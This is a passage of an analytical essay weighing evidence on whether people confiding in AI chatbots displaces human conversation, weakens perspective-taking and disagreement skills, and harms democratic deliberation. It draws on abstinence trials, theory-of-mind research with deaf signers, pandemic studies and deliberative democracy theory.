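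These averages may also hide opposite changes in different people. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) combines an analysis of social media posts with interviews of 18 users. In the posts, companion use was associated with more interpersonal focus, but also with more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In the interviews, users described rehearsing social situations with a companion, but there were also signs of over-reliance and withdrawal from people.

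### Two weeks without AI

The best evidence about displacement comes from an experiment in which people gave up AI. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, 306 of them for 14 days and 319 for one day. The second group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would believe they were in an abstinence study, which should make participants less tempted to give the answers the researchers seemed to want. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

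This design answers a question that the Replika trial could not, because it studies people who already used AI habitually and lets them choose what to do instead. If AI had been displacing human contact, some of that contact should return.

To some extent it did. Compared with the one-day group, and measured against where each group had started, the people who abstained for two weeks:

- became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations;
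- met people in person more often, by 0.18;
- reported more interactions a day, by 0.15;
- felt that they had more social support, by 0.10.

Time spent socializing rose by 0.13 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. However, the gap between the groups widened significantly over the two weeks. Neither emotional state nor general well-being changed.

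These effects are small. With a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, a randomly chosen abstainer would be less lonely than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

Working hours did not change either, which counts against the idea that AI frees up time to spend with other people. If ChatGPT had been saving its users hours of work, those who lost access to it should have worked longer and socialised less.

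When the researchers asked the abstainers how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described little or no change, and about the same proportion described an improvement. Only 8% mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A further 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. As the abstainers remembered it, then, AI's direct replacement of human helpers accounted for only some of the change in their social lives.

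Little of what these people did with AI was personal, as the recipes illustrate, so the experiment did not isolate the emotional and reflective talk that premise 2 is about. It suggests a less obvious route to the same result. When the woman rings her brother to ask how their mother made soup, the conversation may well turn to their father. If she asks ChatGPT instead, that conversation never happens, even though she has confided nothing to a machine. AI could displace conversation in this way even if premise 1 were false and people hardly ever took personal matters to it.

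#### Weaknesses of the experiment

The payments and the selection of participants make the experiment's small effects uncertain. Abstainers received an $80 bonus if they complied, while the one-day group received $5.71. The bonus did not depend on what people said about their social lives, but someone paid to give up AI for two weeks knows what the study is about and may expect to feel better. The researchers also admitted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to AI. Those people might regain the most human contact by stopping, or they might have nobody to turn to.

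About 26% of the one-day group failed to complete the survey at the end of the two weeks, compared with 14% of the abstainers. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the group would look lonelier than it really was, and abstinence would seem to have reduced loneliness. The researchers' main method assumes that the information they had accounts for who left. A second analysis, which gave more weight to remaining participants who resembled those who had left, produced estimates of similar size.

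Participants reported their own loneliness and social contact, and they knew which group they were in. No phone records or location data confirm that the abstainers saw more people. The researchers could partly check compliance, and 81% of the abstainers who finished complied fully. Lapses would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

The researchers also departed from the analysis they had registered in advance. Researchers register a plan so that they can't choose, after seeing the data, whichever method gives the most striking result. The plan was to compare the groups at the end of the two weeks, adjusting for each person's starting level. The published analysis instead uses every survey taken during the study and adjusts for demographic characteristics. Both choices are defensible, and the researchers disclose the changes and say that alternative analyses gave similar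 results. But the result for loneliness has a p-value of 0.028, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if abstinence had no effect. That is close enough to the usual 5% cutoff that the choice of method could decide whether the result counts as significant.

The sample was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but most of the effects found were half that size or smaller. When a sample is too small for the effects being studied, those that reach statistical significance tend to be overestimates. Commercial bias is not an obvious explanation for the result. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no part in the design or analysis, and the findings are not favorable to its product.

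Two of the results fit displacement less well than the main findings do. People who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, although they had more time to regain. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become more deeply embedded in their routines.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the abstainers were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 standard deviations, even though they had gone back to using AI. Logs shared by some participants showed no significant difference in use between the groups. If AI had been keeping the abstainers from other people, some of their loneliness should have returned when they resumed using it. They may have revived friendships that lasted. But they also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, so part of the benefit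 may have come from completing a hard task.

### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect, but their Replika trial could not have detected an effect as small as the 0.10 to 0.18 standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues found. Because the comparison group played word games, the trial would also have missed any displacement caused only by the time spent on the chatbot. The two trials also tested different changes. Guingrich and Graziano added ten minutes of an unfamiliar chatbot to people's days, while Zhao and colleagues removed an assistant that people had come to rely on. Giving up a habit need not have the opposite effect of starting one. People without ChatGPT for two weeks may ask their relatives for help, but over a year they might go back to search engines.

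Most of the remaining disagreement comes from self-selection. The Character.AI studies describe people who chose to use companions, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest that loneliness is one reason people do so. In such a group, little human contact and heavy use will go together whether or not use reduces contact. A randomised trial removes this problem but creates another, because most of the people it assigns to a chatbot would not have sought one out.

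The findings suggest that isolated people are more inclined to turn to chatbots for company, and that regular use of AI then slightly reduces many users' contact with other people. The evidence that chatbots supplement human contact is weaker, consisting mainly of trials that found no harm and reports of a greater wish for company. Nobody has shown that using a chatbot leads people to talk to each other more.

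### How much displacement the evidence allows

Zhao's result for daily interactions gives the most direct estimate for regular users of general-purpose assistants. Allowing for sampling error, it is compatible with an increase of about 0.04 to 0.26 standard deviations when people stop using AI. If such users spoke to ten people on an average day, with a standard deviation of five (invented but plausible figures), giving up AI would add between 0.2 and 1.3 people a day, or 2% to 13%, with a best estimate of about 0.8. The true effect could be zero if expectation or uneven drop-out produced the whole result.

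Only an upper limit is available for how much confiding in people, as distinct from contact of any kind, AI directly replaces. On the rough estimate given earlier, AI accounts for about 5% to 17% of the average ChatGPT user's personal conversations. That estimate treats every AI conversation as replacing one with a person, so the direct loss can't exceed that share and is probably smaller. Indirect losses, like the call about the soup, would add to this, and nobody has measured how often such calls turn personal.

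For the average user, then, premise 2 is probably true to a small extent, and AI looks unlikely to replace human conversation wholesale. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for the several million people who may confide in AI most days, because no trial has taken a companion away from people who depend on one, and the most intensive users were the most likely to drop out of the Character.AI follow-up. AI could replace almost no conversation for those of them who had nobody to talk to in the first place, but it could replace most of what someone like the 24-year-old in The Rithm Project's study, who had people to talk to but no longer wanted to burden them, once told other people.

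## How people learn to take another's perspective and to disagree

Premise 3 is that people learn to take another's perspective and to disagree well by practising with other people, and that they need continued practice to keep these skills. The first claim could be true without the second. People have to get into the water to learn to swim, but those who learned as children can usually still swim after years away from it. If social skills last in the same way, confiding in AI might hold back children's development of these skills without affecting adults who already have them.

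These skills include several abilities. To settle the quarrel, the woman has to know that her brother may believe things she doesn't, such as that their father would be happier with company. She has to work out what her brother does believe. She also has to want to know, which may be the hardest part when she is angry. When he mentions the care home, she has to control her temper long enough to hear him out, and if she fails, she has to ring him the next day and make peace.

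Psychologists have studied for some forty years how children come to know that other people hold different beliefs. They have also tested how accurately people infer others' thoughts and feelings, asked people how much they try to do so, and measured self-control. There is much less research on how people learn to repair a relationship. The richest evidence therefore concerns an ability that nearly every adult already has, and it applies more to children than to the adults who make up most of the electorate.

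### Quarrels between equals

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget questioned children about the rules of marbles. Younger children regarded the rules as sacred because they came from adults or older children, but did not follow them consistently. From about age ten, children treated the rules as an agreement that the players could change if everyone consented.

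Piaget thought that children learn to take another's perspective largely by dealing with other children. A child who disagrees with a parent usually has to obey, and can do so without understanding why. When two children of the same age disagree about whether a marble is out, neither can give the other orders. The game stops until one of them finds a reason the other will accept, and to do that he has to consider how the other sees it. A chatbot is like neither the parent nor the other child, because it doesn't give the child orders and has no stake in the outcome.

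The American psychologist Robert Selman later described perspective-taking as developing in levels. He told children stories and asked what each person in them would think and feel. In one story, Holly has promised her father that she will stop climbing trees, then finds a friend's kitten stuck in a tree.

| Level | Approximate age | What the child understands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3–6 | Assumes that the father will feel as Holly does |
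| 1 | 5–9 | Sees that the father may be angry because he doesn't know about the kitten |
| 2 | 7–12 | Sees that Holly can imagine how her father will judge her reasons |
| 3 | 10–15 | Looks at Holly and her father together, as an outsider would |
| 4 | 12 to adulthood | Sees that values and social position shape both points of view |

Democratic argument depends most on the last two levels. The woman reaches level 3 if she can see how the quarrel would look to a neighbour who likes them both. She reaches level 4 if she notices that she and her brother grew up with different ideas of what daughters and sons owe their parents. Selman places both levels in adolescence, so a child who has only just learned that other people can be mistaken still has most of this development ahead.

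Both theories describe the order in which abilities appear better than they show what causes them. Piaget also placed some abilities at too late an age. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) notes that he believed children could not understand what another person sees until about age nine, whereas later researchers found that three-year-olds easily say what someone across the table is looking at.

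It is also unclear whether children learn this mainly from other children. Scientific American's *The kids are all right* describes a study in which University of Virginia researchers observed how mothers responded when their 13-year-olds asked for help, then watched the same 184 teenagers with their closest friends every year until age 19. Those with more empathetic mothers showed their friends more empathy throughout. Inherited temperament could explain part of the link, but the finding is some evidence against the idea that adults mostly teach obedience. Piaget was contrasting friends with parents who give orders, but parents can also help children understand other people, as when a parent explains to one daughter why the other hit her.

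### What deaf children miss

The strongest evidence that conversation matters comes from research on whether children understand that someone else can hold a false belief. In a typical test, a child watches one puppet put a toy in a box and leave, and a second puppet move the toy to another box. The child passes by saying that the first puppet will look where it left the toy. Most children pass by age four or five, according to *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011). Deaf children who have not had access to a sign language pass only at about nine or ten.

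Peterson and Siegal, in *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism*, summarised 11 studies of deaf children and concluded that those from hearing families are likely to be delayed in developing a theory of mind. These children generally did no better than autistic people of similar mental age. Deafness itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Woolfe, Want and Siegal (2002), in *Signposts to Development*, found that deaf children who had signed with their deaf parents from birth did better than those who had hearing parents and learned to sign later, even though the late signers were older. Most deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom become fluent signers, so the children miss most of the conversation around them about what people think, want and mistakenly believe.

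Researchers were able to separate the effects of language from those of age by studying deaf adults in Nicaragua. The country's first school for deaf children opened in the 1970s, and the pupils, who had no common language, invented a simple system of signs. Younger pupils who arrived later built it into a full language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas, in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), tested signers from both groups. The older signers used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they failed a false-belief test that required little language. Two years later, many of them had learned such signs, and those who had now passed the test. Tager-Flusberg explains that they learned the signs by mixing with the younger signers.

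This result counts against the idea that the ability develops only in childhood. It also suggests that decades of living among people were not enough to develop it without words for mental states. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning a language contributes something "over and above social experience".

Gagne and Coppola studied four sociable deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never acquired a conventional language. These "homesigners" communicated with hearing relatives and friends using gestures they had invented. They easily identified what another person could see. To test whether they understood that someone can hold a false belief, the researchers showed each participant plates of cookies and let them discover that the cookies on the fullest plate were fake. A newcomer who didn't know this then saw the same plates, and the participant earned money for predicting which one the newcomer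 would think best. No homesigner passed this test or a second one, which used a matchbox that contained a key.

The comparison groups make this finding harder to interpret. Of six signers from the first group at the school, three passed the cookie test and one passed the matchbox test. Of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling, four passed the cookie test and three passed the matchbox test. Those who failed included people who farmed or sold food for a living, and it is hard to believe they didn't know a customer could be mistaken. With only four homesigners, their results could also be due to chance. Half of the other 14 participants passed the cookie test, and at that rate all four homesigners would fail it one time in 16. Four of the 14 passed the matchbox test, and at that rate all four homesigners would fail it about one time in four.

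Five of the six signers had taken the same kind of test ten years earlier, and their scores had not improved after another decade of social contact. Gagne and Coppola note that the gains Pyers and Senghas found did not extend to every false-belief task. They also suggest that some adults may never fully develop this ability because relatives and neighbours who know them well fill in what they fail to understand, so they never have to improve.

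Critics doubt how much these tests reveal about daily life. Begby, in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, argues that researchers should weigh the scores against observations of deaf people handling complex everyday situations. Early conversation also doesn't explain every result. *Understanding theory of mind in deaf and hearing college students* reports that deaf students did worse than hearing students at recognising sarcasm and at more advanced false-belief tasks, whether or not they had early access to sign or speech. A review of the field, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, criticises that study for including students who had failed the control questions. Still, the studies of children agree well enough to support the modest conclusion that children who miss out on conversation about thoughts and feelings learn later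 than other children to reason about what people believe.

### People or only words

If children need conversation about minds to learn to take another's perspective, they may need to have it with people, or they may only need to hear the language. The difference matters because a chatbot can supply plenty of that language. For example, it can tell a child that a puppet thinks the toy is in the box, or that Granny was cross because she believed nobody had rung.

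There is good reason to think that language contributes much to children's understanding of what other people believe. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* discusses studies in which deaf children's vocabulary and grasp of certain sentences predicted how well they understood false belief, even on tests that used as few words as possible. These sentences put one statement inside another, as in "Fred thought that Mary was sleeping", which can be true even when Mary is awake. A child who has mastered this form can use it to separate what a person believes from the facts, and its grammar does not require the speaker to be human.

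However, the Nicaraguan evidence can't show that human company is unnecessary for learning to take another's perspective. The homesigners had company but no shared language, and the signers who improved had both. Nobody has studied people who acquired a full language without human company, and creating such a group would be unethical. The older signers also learned their new signs by using them with people who had thoughts of their own, which may be part of why the signs were useful.

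*Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding* offers another account, in which social experience helps children use the concept of a belief by teaching them to notice what others believe and bring it to mind when it matters. They don't acquire the concept itself from other people. The article cites a study in which deaf 23-month-olds with hearing parents failed a false-belief test that didn't require them to answer questions, while hearing children of that age passed. On this account, experience with people should matter throughout life, because an adult who has the concept can still fail to apply it. That would support the second half of premise 3, but for adults it is still a prediction.

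An AI that talks about beliefs and feelings might therefore do some of what a parent does to help a child develop the most basic of these abilities. We can infer little from the evidence about the others, such as keeping one's temper or making peace. Children probably need friends to learn when a friend will accept an apology, even though anyone can teach them the word "sorry".

### Children with less contact

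Researchers can also test premise 3 by studying children who spent more or less time together in person than usual. In *Five Days at Outdoor Education Camp Without Screens* (2014), Yalda Uhls and colleagues compared 51 preteens who spent five days at a nature camp, where they had no phones, televisions or computers, with 54 who stayed at school and used screens as usual. The campers improved more at reading emotions from photographs of faces and from silent scenes on video.

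The camp in this study changed much more than screen use. The children slept away from home, hiked and spent all day with each other, and the researchers did not randomly assign individual children to attend. People often cite the study as proof that screens damage empathy, but the result is more useful for premise 3, since the extra hours together may have been what helped. The study was also small, ran for only a few days and measured one narrow skill, with no evidence that the gain lasted.

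The pandemic cut children's contact with other people on a far larger scale. *The COVID-19 pandemic and social cognitive outcomes in early childhood* (Scott, Nguyentran and Sullivan, 2024) compared 41 preschoolers in California tested before the lockdown with 55 tested after it, all between three and a half and five and a half years old. The researchers had begun the testing for another purpose. The later group did worse on false-belief tests, even an easy one that children in earlier studies had passed at two and a half, but their language and self-control were no worse.

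When Scott and colleagues divided the families by income and education, children did significantly worse after the lockdown only in the lower half. Preschools closed for both halves, so lost contact with other children can't fully explain the difference unless better-off parents made up for it. The researchers suggest that strained parents talked less with their children about thoughts and feelings, but they had no record of how the families spent their time. They also tested different children before and after the lockdown, so some of the gap may come from differences between the families.

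Later results make lost contact with playmates an even less likely explanation. *Before and after lockdown*, from the International Congress of Infant Studies, reports that children tested as late as May 2024 did no better than those tested soon after restrictions ended. If the children tested in May 2024 were the same ages as those in the first analysis, they were between about seven months and two and a half years old when California lifted its stay-at-home order in June 2021. The youngest were hardly old enough then to play with other children, let alone quarrel with them. Either something about early family life in those years had a lasting effect, or the two groups differed for some other reason.

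A much larger study, by Judith Perrigo's team, points to a small social loss. HealthDay's *Pandemic Set Kindergarteners Back Developmentally* (2025) reports that American children who started school after the pandemic scored slightly lower in social competence than those who started earlier. Scores fell most in language and thinking and in communication, while emotional maturity rose. *A Snapshot of Peer Relationships in Children and Youth* describes the early evidence on preschoolers' social development as mixed.

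Self-control may depend more directly on contact with other children. AlphaGalileo's *Children’s development set back years by Covid lockdowns, study reveals* reports that British children who were in reception, the first year of school, when the pandemic began made smaller gains in executive function than those who were still in preschool. Executive function is the set of abilities people use to hold back an impulse and switch between tasks. The researchers suggest that reception is when children learn to manage themselves among classmates. That would fit Piaget, but these children missed lessons and routines as well as quarrels with classmates, and many also caught Covid more often.

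*Elementary students’ social, emotional, and cognitive development during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of North American research, reports that teachers similarly blamed children's difficulties on missed practice in cooperating and compromising. In a survey described in Education Week's *‘Crying, Yelling, Shutting Down’* (2025), teachers of the youngest pupils said that children had more trouble sharing, cooperating and taking turns than five years before. Those comparisons rely on memory, though, and Scientific American describes experiments in which adults judged today's children harshly partly because they projected their own current abilities onto children of the past.

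Downey and Gibbs (2020), in *Kids These Days*, avoided that problem by using ratings teachers and parents made at the time. They compared two nationally representative groups of American children from the same long-running study, one from 1998 and one from 2010. Neither teachers nor parents rated the later group's face-to-face social skills as worse. Within each group, children who spent a lot of time with screens developed much like those who spent little. The exception was children who played online games or used social networks many times a day, who had poorer social skills.

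This is good evidence against a general decline in those years, although teachers may judge a child against the rest of the class, in which case a decline that affected every child equally would not appear in the ratings. The exception was the heaviest users, who also stand out among adults who confide in AI. Children with poor social skills may have gone online because playing with others was hard for them. Neither group of children had chatbots that could hold a conversation.

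### The fall and rise of student empathy

Many writers who fear that technology is eroding empathy cite *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2011), by the psychologist Sara Konrath and colleagues. The study combined 72 samples, totaling 13,737 students, who had filled in the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Concern for others fell most sharply over those years, followed by perspective-taking.

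Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018*, extended the record by nine years and found that the decline had reversed, with both measures rising since 2009. Two nationally representative surveys of young people showed the same rise, one in perspective-taking and one in concern for others. Scientific American puts the lowest point at 2007 and reports that by 2018 empathy was the highest on record. The 2024 study got much less press coverage than the first, and people still cite the earlier fall as if it had continued.

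Empathy therefore rose while smartphones and social media were becoming part of student life, so it is hard to argue that every technology that changes how people talk must reduce empathy. Chatbots still might, since messages on a phone mostly come from other people and the data end four years before ChatGPT appeared.

The questionnaire asks people to describe themselves, for example whether they try to imagine how things look to a friend. It therefore measures how much they want to understand others, or want to seem to, rather than how well they do it. A generation that hears a lot about empathy at school may rate itself higher without behaving any differently. But if the answers are even partly accurate, the wish to understand other people can change noticeably within ten years. Konrath and colleagues found signs that the trends were related to changes in how people deal with one another,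 though this kind of comparison can't establish a cause.

### Imagining and asking

Most people think they would understand someone better if they put themselves in that person's place. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 336 people read about experiments that compared participants told to do this with participants given no such instruction. About two-thirds of the readers predicted that the first group would judge others more accurately.

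Across 24 experiments, participants tried to read emotions from faces and postures, spot lies and fake smiles, and predict what partners or strangers would like. Those who tried to adopt the other person's perspective relied less on their own point of view, but what they imagined instead was no more accurate and, if anything, slightly less so.

For the 25th experiment, the researchers recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements. Some predictors could use any method they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person, and others first spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

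| Method | Average error, in scale points | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Those who asked got about twice as many answers right as those who imagined, yet they rated their confidence no higher. Every group greatly overestimated its own accuracy. People who asked about only half the statements improved only on that half. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of related research, concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works. Someone who imagines her brother's reasons may feel as sure of them as if she had asked him.

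The experiment made asking easier than it usually is. The partners were on good terms, had nothing to hide and discussed the same statements that would be on the test. A brother in the middle of a quarrel might refuse to answer or say something he doesn't mean. But the researchers chose largely unrelated statements, whereas a brother's reply about the care home would probably also reveal something about money, guilt and how tired he is.

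These results weaken premise 3 in one way. If practised adults don't become more accurate by deliberately imagining another person's view, losing some practice at it may not make them much less accurate. But Eyal and colleagues cite experiments in which imagining another person's view had other benefits, such as reducing prejudice and helping negotiators cooperate. In competitive negotiations, though, people who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be.

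A woman who wants to understand her brother's view might call a friend or call him. The friend can pass on what she knows about him, but if she has never met him, she is imagining his view just as a chatbot would. The woman may lose very little understanding of her brother by talking to a chatbot instead of that friend, but she loses a great deal if the chatbot replaces the call to him, because only he can tell her first-hand what he thinks.

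### Whether adults lose the skills through disuse

There is little direct evidence on whether adults' social skills decay without use. In a 1998 review of research on other skills, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people who had gone more than a year without using a skill performed far worse than they had at the end of training. But those were mostly skills taught in work and military courses, which people can stop using altogether. Nearly everyone keeps talking to other people, and most adults have had decades of practice.

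The amount of practice lost also matters. By the rough estimates given earlier, the average ChatGPT user still has at least five in six of her personal conversations with people, so she keeps most of her practice. If adult skills do decay with disuse, the effect should appear first among the heaviest users, but nobody has followed them long enough to find out.

A change of habit is more plausible than a loss of ability. Eyal and colleagues explain that considering another person's view takes time, effort and a reason to bother, and that people fall back on their own view when any of these is missing. Gagne and Coppola likewise note that even well-educated adults often fail to use an understanding of other minds that they clearly have. After a year of talking through such evenings with a chatbot, the woman would still know that her brother has reasons, but she might be less used to asking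 what they are, or less willing to listen to his full answer.

Adults can also get better at taking another's perspective. The Nicaraguan signers learned to reason about false beliefs in adulthood, although they were gaining a language they had lacked, a much bigger change than a few more conversations with friends. Their progress suggests that adults who have fallen out of practice might recover, but it doesn't show how quickly or whether they would want to.

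### How well the premise holds at different ages

For young children, the first half of the premise is probably true. Studies of deaf children strongly support the claim that conversation about thoughts and feelings helps children understand other minds. The evidence is weaker that this conversation has to be with people, and weaker still for Piaget's view that quarrels between equals teach something that kind and talkative parents can't. The pandemic studies fit the premise loosely. They found small or uneven losses, which researchers can't trace to missing playmates. A chatbot that replaced conversation with a parent would be more worrying than one that replaced an occasional game.

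For adolescents, the premise is plausible but has little direct support. Selman's later levels of perspective-taking develop at this age, so teenagers have more to lose than adults if practice matters. In countries with high use, they are also closer than most people to confiding in AI on a large scale. The evidence consists of a study of a five-day camp, a link between mothers' empathy and how teenagers treat their friends, and questionnaires in which students' empathy fell and then recovered. None of it tests whether teenagers who take their quarrels to a chatbot become worse at disagreeing with people.

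The claim that adults need to keep practicing these skills is unproven, and the average user seems to lose too little practice for the loss to do much damage. Adults who stop asking other people what they think mainly lose information, and they lose it immediately, even if their skills remain good.

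## Why democratic theory cares about private conversation

Premise 4 is that collective deliberation draws on social skills and on everyday talk itself. Psychology experiments can measure how political conversation affects the people who take part, but they can't settle whether it is bad for a democracy if its citizens learn less about each other. That requires a theory of what makes democratic decisions legitimate. Someone who believes that voters need only choose between parties could accept every experimental result and still see no harm to democracy if everyone confided in chatbots.

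### Laws that citizens can justify to each other

Deliberative democrats hold that the side that wins a vote still owes the losers reasons to obey a law they opposed. According to Gutmann and Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, these must be reasons that free and equal people seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. Suppose a parliament makes families pay more for the care of elderly parents, and a woman who wants to keep her father at home asks why. The law's supporters could reply that otherwise people who own nothing would pay taxes so that she could inherit a house. She may think this a bad argument, but unlike "We had the votes," it answers her, because it treats her as someone who shares in governing.

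Gutmann and Thompson add that citizens must exchange their reasons in public, "not merely in the privacy of one's mind". They contrast this with the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher Rousseau, whose citizens each reflect alone on what is right for the whole society and then meet to vote. Those citizens could reflect with a chatbot, and Rousseau's democracy might lose nothing. For deliberative democrats, giving reasons shows respect for the people who must live under the law, and it gives opponents something to contest later. For example, the American government justified invading Iraq in 2003 by citing weapons of mass destruction, a claim that critics could keep testing after the invasion. Gutmann and Thompson argue that the losing side accepts a decision more readily if it has a chance of reversing it.

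Deliberative democracy does not require everyone to deliberate about everything. Gutmann and Thompson allow bargaining and even secret operations, provided that someone justifies these methods in a deliberative process at some point. But if only public reasons count, it is hard to see how two friends talking in a kitchen affect the legitimacy of a law.

### From private talk to public decisions

Owen and Smith, in *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, describe the "two-track model" of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The model separates the informal public sphere, where citizens form opinions, from the representative institutions that make binding decisions, and it stresses how opinions get from one to the other. Mansbridge, in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, quotes Habermas's principle that a statute is legitimate only if it can win the assent of all citizens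 in a lawful process of discussion. By that standard, a parliament could debate care well and still fall short if it never heard from people who look after their parents.

Neblo and White (2018), in *Politics in Translation*, describe a loop that starts with citizens' concerns, passes through parties, interest groups, legislatures and government offices, and returns to citizens, who live with the new rules and accept or resist them. Four conditions have to hold wherever one part of the loop passes something to another. In the case of the woman and her father, a carers' association has to know that people like her exist (awareness) and turn her story into a proposal that officials can understand (translatability). The officials have to take the proposal seriously (receptivity) and be able to change the rules in response (flexibility). The message can also become garbled on the way. Influence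 also runs in both directions, because parties and parliaments frame the choices that citizens react to.

This loop begins with people who have a concern to express, but often they have only a bad mood or a recurring quarrel and don't yet think of it as something a party or parliament might discuss. Mansbridge's essay *Everyday Talk in the Deliberative System* (1999) is largely about how such private troubles become political concerns.

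### Housework and an insult

Mansbridge wanted deliberative democrats to pay attention to talk about anything the public ought to discuss, including social norms that no government should enforce. For example, a wife in the 1950s who cooked and cleaned every evening after a day's paid work might have blamed her husband's character, or her own. If she talked to other wives and heard about the same arrangement and the same excuses, she had reason to think the cause lay outside her marriage. She could then ask why men expected this instead of why her husband wouldn't help, and that is a question for everyone, even if housework can't be divided by law.

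According to GovLoop's summary of the essay, feminist discussion of sexual politics would have gone very differently in legislative hearings and televised debates, if it had happened at all. It began over back fences and in consciousness-raising groups, where women told each other about their lives. The philosopher Nancy Fraser warns against confusing public discussion of a matter with handing it to the state or the market, because people who do so mistake a demand to discuss housework and child care for a demand to turn them into paid services.

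Private talk also helps determine which political ideas catch on. Mansbridge and Flaster (2007), in *The cultural politics of everyday discourse*, traced the term "male chauvinist", which Americans coined around 1934. They found a process resembling evolution, in which activists in close-knit groups, such as the Communist Party in the 1930s and the women's movement in the late 1960s, produced many new concepts. People who might never attend a meeting then picked out the ones they could use, mostly to persuade somebody. If a wife calls her husband a male chauvinist and he stops to think, she will probably use the phrase again and her friends may borrow it. If he only laughs, she may drop it. In this way, ordinary people influence "the ideas and symbols available to the political process", as well as voting and answering polls (Mansbridge, quoted in Williams, 2012, *Beyond the Empirical-Normative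 Divide*).

An insult is hardly a model of mutual respect, so Mansbridge needed standards that could make room for it. She began with the ones theorists use for formal deliberation and argued for applying them more loosely to everyday talk. GovLoop gives her reasons:

| Standard | What it asks of a formal debate | Why private talk may depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Speakers state their reasons openly | People may need to put a thought badly in private before they can put it well |
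| Accountability | Decision-makers answer to those they affect | People think more freely when nobody will hold them to their words |
| Reciprocity | Speakers offer reasons that others can accept | Subordinates sometimes need anger to get a hearing |
| Consensus | Speakers look for agreement | Talk of the common good can hide a real conflict |
| Reliance on reasons | Only reasons settle the outcome | People seldom reason well about matters they don't care about |

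GovLoop's blogger illustrates this with an invented scene. A university department is debating why so few women enrol, and the chairman insists that few are qualified. In the coffee break, a junior colleague and old friend tells him to get over his male chauvinism. He is about to laugh when he sees how angry she is. He goes away to think and later changes his vote. If she had said this in the meeting, she would have broken its rules and he would have had to defend himself in front of everyone. The scene proves nothing, but it shows that the remark's effect depends on his trusting her and caring that she is angry.

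Mansbridge judges private talk by what it adds to the deliberative system as a whole, which should be respectful and open-minded even if some exchanges within it are not. Private talk can fail this test. Hayat, Talpin and Vitiello (2023), in *Jane Mansbridge, Political Science between Facts and Norms*, recount her study of the campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality of the sexes into the American constitution and failed in the early 1980s. The campaigners valued listening but listened mostly to each other. They developed what she called "institutional deafness" and could not hear their opponents' arguments well enough to answer them.

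### When one part makes up for another

In 2012 Mansbridge and seven other theorists developed the idea into a "systemic approach" to deliberative democracy. In the definition that Owen and Smith quote, the parts of a deliberative system depend on each other and divide the work, and critics should judge the whole system as well as each part.

A part can therefore be useful even if it is not very deliberative. The political theorist Robert Goodin uses the stages of representative government as an example: the party caucus, the parliamentary debate, the election campaign and the bargaining afterwards. None meets every standard of good deliberation, but each can supply something the others lack, provided they come in the right order. Hayat and colleagues give the harder case of protesters who block a road. The protesters are not exchanging reasons with anyone, but they may alert the public to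 a group that an official consultation left out.

This creates a serious difficulty for premise 4. If the parts of the system can make up for each other, fewer private conversations need not harm the system. Unions, reporters or researchers who study how families spend their time could also have discovered that wives did most of the housework. Neblo and White recommend having several parts of the system do similar work because it makes a concern less likely to go unnoticed. Anyone who argues that democratic deliberation will get worse because people confide less in each other has to show that no other part of the system will make up for the loss.

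Compensation has limits, though, because under the 2012 definition some parts do work that others can't do as well. A survey can count people with a problem once researchers know what to ask, but it is poor at finding a problem that nobody has described. Compensation also depends on somebody noticing the gap. Neblo and White point out that even local newspapers are unlikely to report on a neighbourhood meeting. A conversation that never took place is much harder to notice than a meeting.

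Owen and Smith's more basic objection, as Hejny and Andersen (2016) describe it, is that the systemic approach could lead people to call a system deliberative when it contains little actual deliberation. Whether that matters depends on why we value talk between citizens. If we value it for the information and arguments it produces, any institution that produces them equally well will do, but if citizens owe each other reasons for the laws they impose, a well-run ministry can't fulfill that duty for them.

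### Whether the other person has to be there

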